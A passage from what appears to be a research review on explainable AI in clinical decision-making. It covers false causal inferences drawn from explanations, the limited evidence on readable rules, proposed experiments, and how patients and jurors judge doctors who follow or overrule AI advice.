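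Explanations can also suggest false causes. *Causality in Explainable AI*, by CHAI, a UK research group on causality in healthcare, describes a hypothetical tool that rates a patient as at risk of sepsis and lists low blood pressure as the main factor. This means only that the low reading raised the tool's estimate of risk. A doctor may conclude that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure, when the cause might be a drug.

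*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, credits these methods with helping surgical teams discuss individual patients and notice implausible behaviour in a model. It also warns that the explanations only approximate the model and can change with the method that produces them.

Most of this criticism does not apply to readable rules, because a doctor who reads the rule itself does not depend on an approximation. The problem of false causes is harder to avoid. A doctor who reads "Drug B if 60 or over" knows exactly what decided the recommendation, but she may still invent a wrong reason why older patients do better on B.

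The experiments on explanations say little about readable rules, because few of them tested anything similar:

- Jacobs and colleagues' heuristics were readable, and clinicians who received wrong advice scored highest with them, at 0.33. But the heuristics accompanied made-up recommendations and were not the rule that produced them, and the advantage over other explanations was not significant.
- *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) compared explanations based on a scoring system with feature explanations and none. Participants were right 51% of the time alone and did better with any of the three, with no significant difference between them. The AI was right for 80% of the patients. Each condition had only five patients and one wrong recommendation, so it was a weak test of whether a score helps people catch mistakes.
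- *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* showed decision trees to perfusionists, who run heart-lung machines during surgery. It collected their opinions and did not measure their decisions.

A direct test would give two groups of prescribers the same recommendations and show only one group the underlying rule. Some of the recommendations should be wrong for a reason that a doctor could notice. For example, a frail patient with little muscle can have a low creatinine level, which makes their kidneys seem healthier than they are. A doctor who saw that the rule relied on kidney function would have a reason to doubt its recommendation for that patient. Researchers could adapt the design of *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), in which 372 Danish primary care physicians made decisions about urinary infections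 before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. The study compared AI with established tools while keeping the signal's accuracy constant.

Results on written cases may not carry over to patients. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but made outcomes worse in use. A trial in real clinics, such as the University of Oxford's trial of a tool for choosing antidepressants, can show whether the tool as a whole helps patients. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers would also have to randomise some doctors to the same tool without the explanation.

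### How others judge a doctor who follows or rejects advice

Doctors' decisions about AI advice also depend on how they expect others to judge them. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) points out that doctors already order extra tests and refer patients to specialists partly to protect themselves against claims of negligence. A doctor worried about being sued might also record an AI's explanation in the notes for protection, whether or not it improved the decision.

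Patients may respect a doctor less if the doctor disagrees with an AI. Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, reports that people who had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model thought the doctor was lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed. A simulated therapy session is very different from getting a prescription from a doctor the patient knows.

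In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults, as potential jurors, to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI and whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor. A doctor who overrules an AI in order to give standard care may therefore be less protected from blame than she expects.

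The scenarios varied the advice and the doctor's response, but not whether the doctor could explain the advice. Jurors might be more forgiving of a doctor who could point to a two-line rule, or they might care more about a successful clinical trial. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors cases with the same harm and recommendation, with a readable rule in one version and strong validation results in the other.
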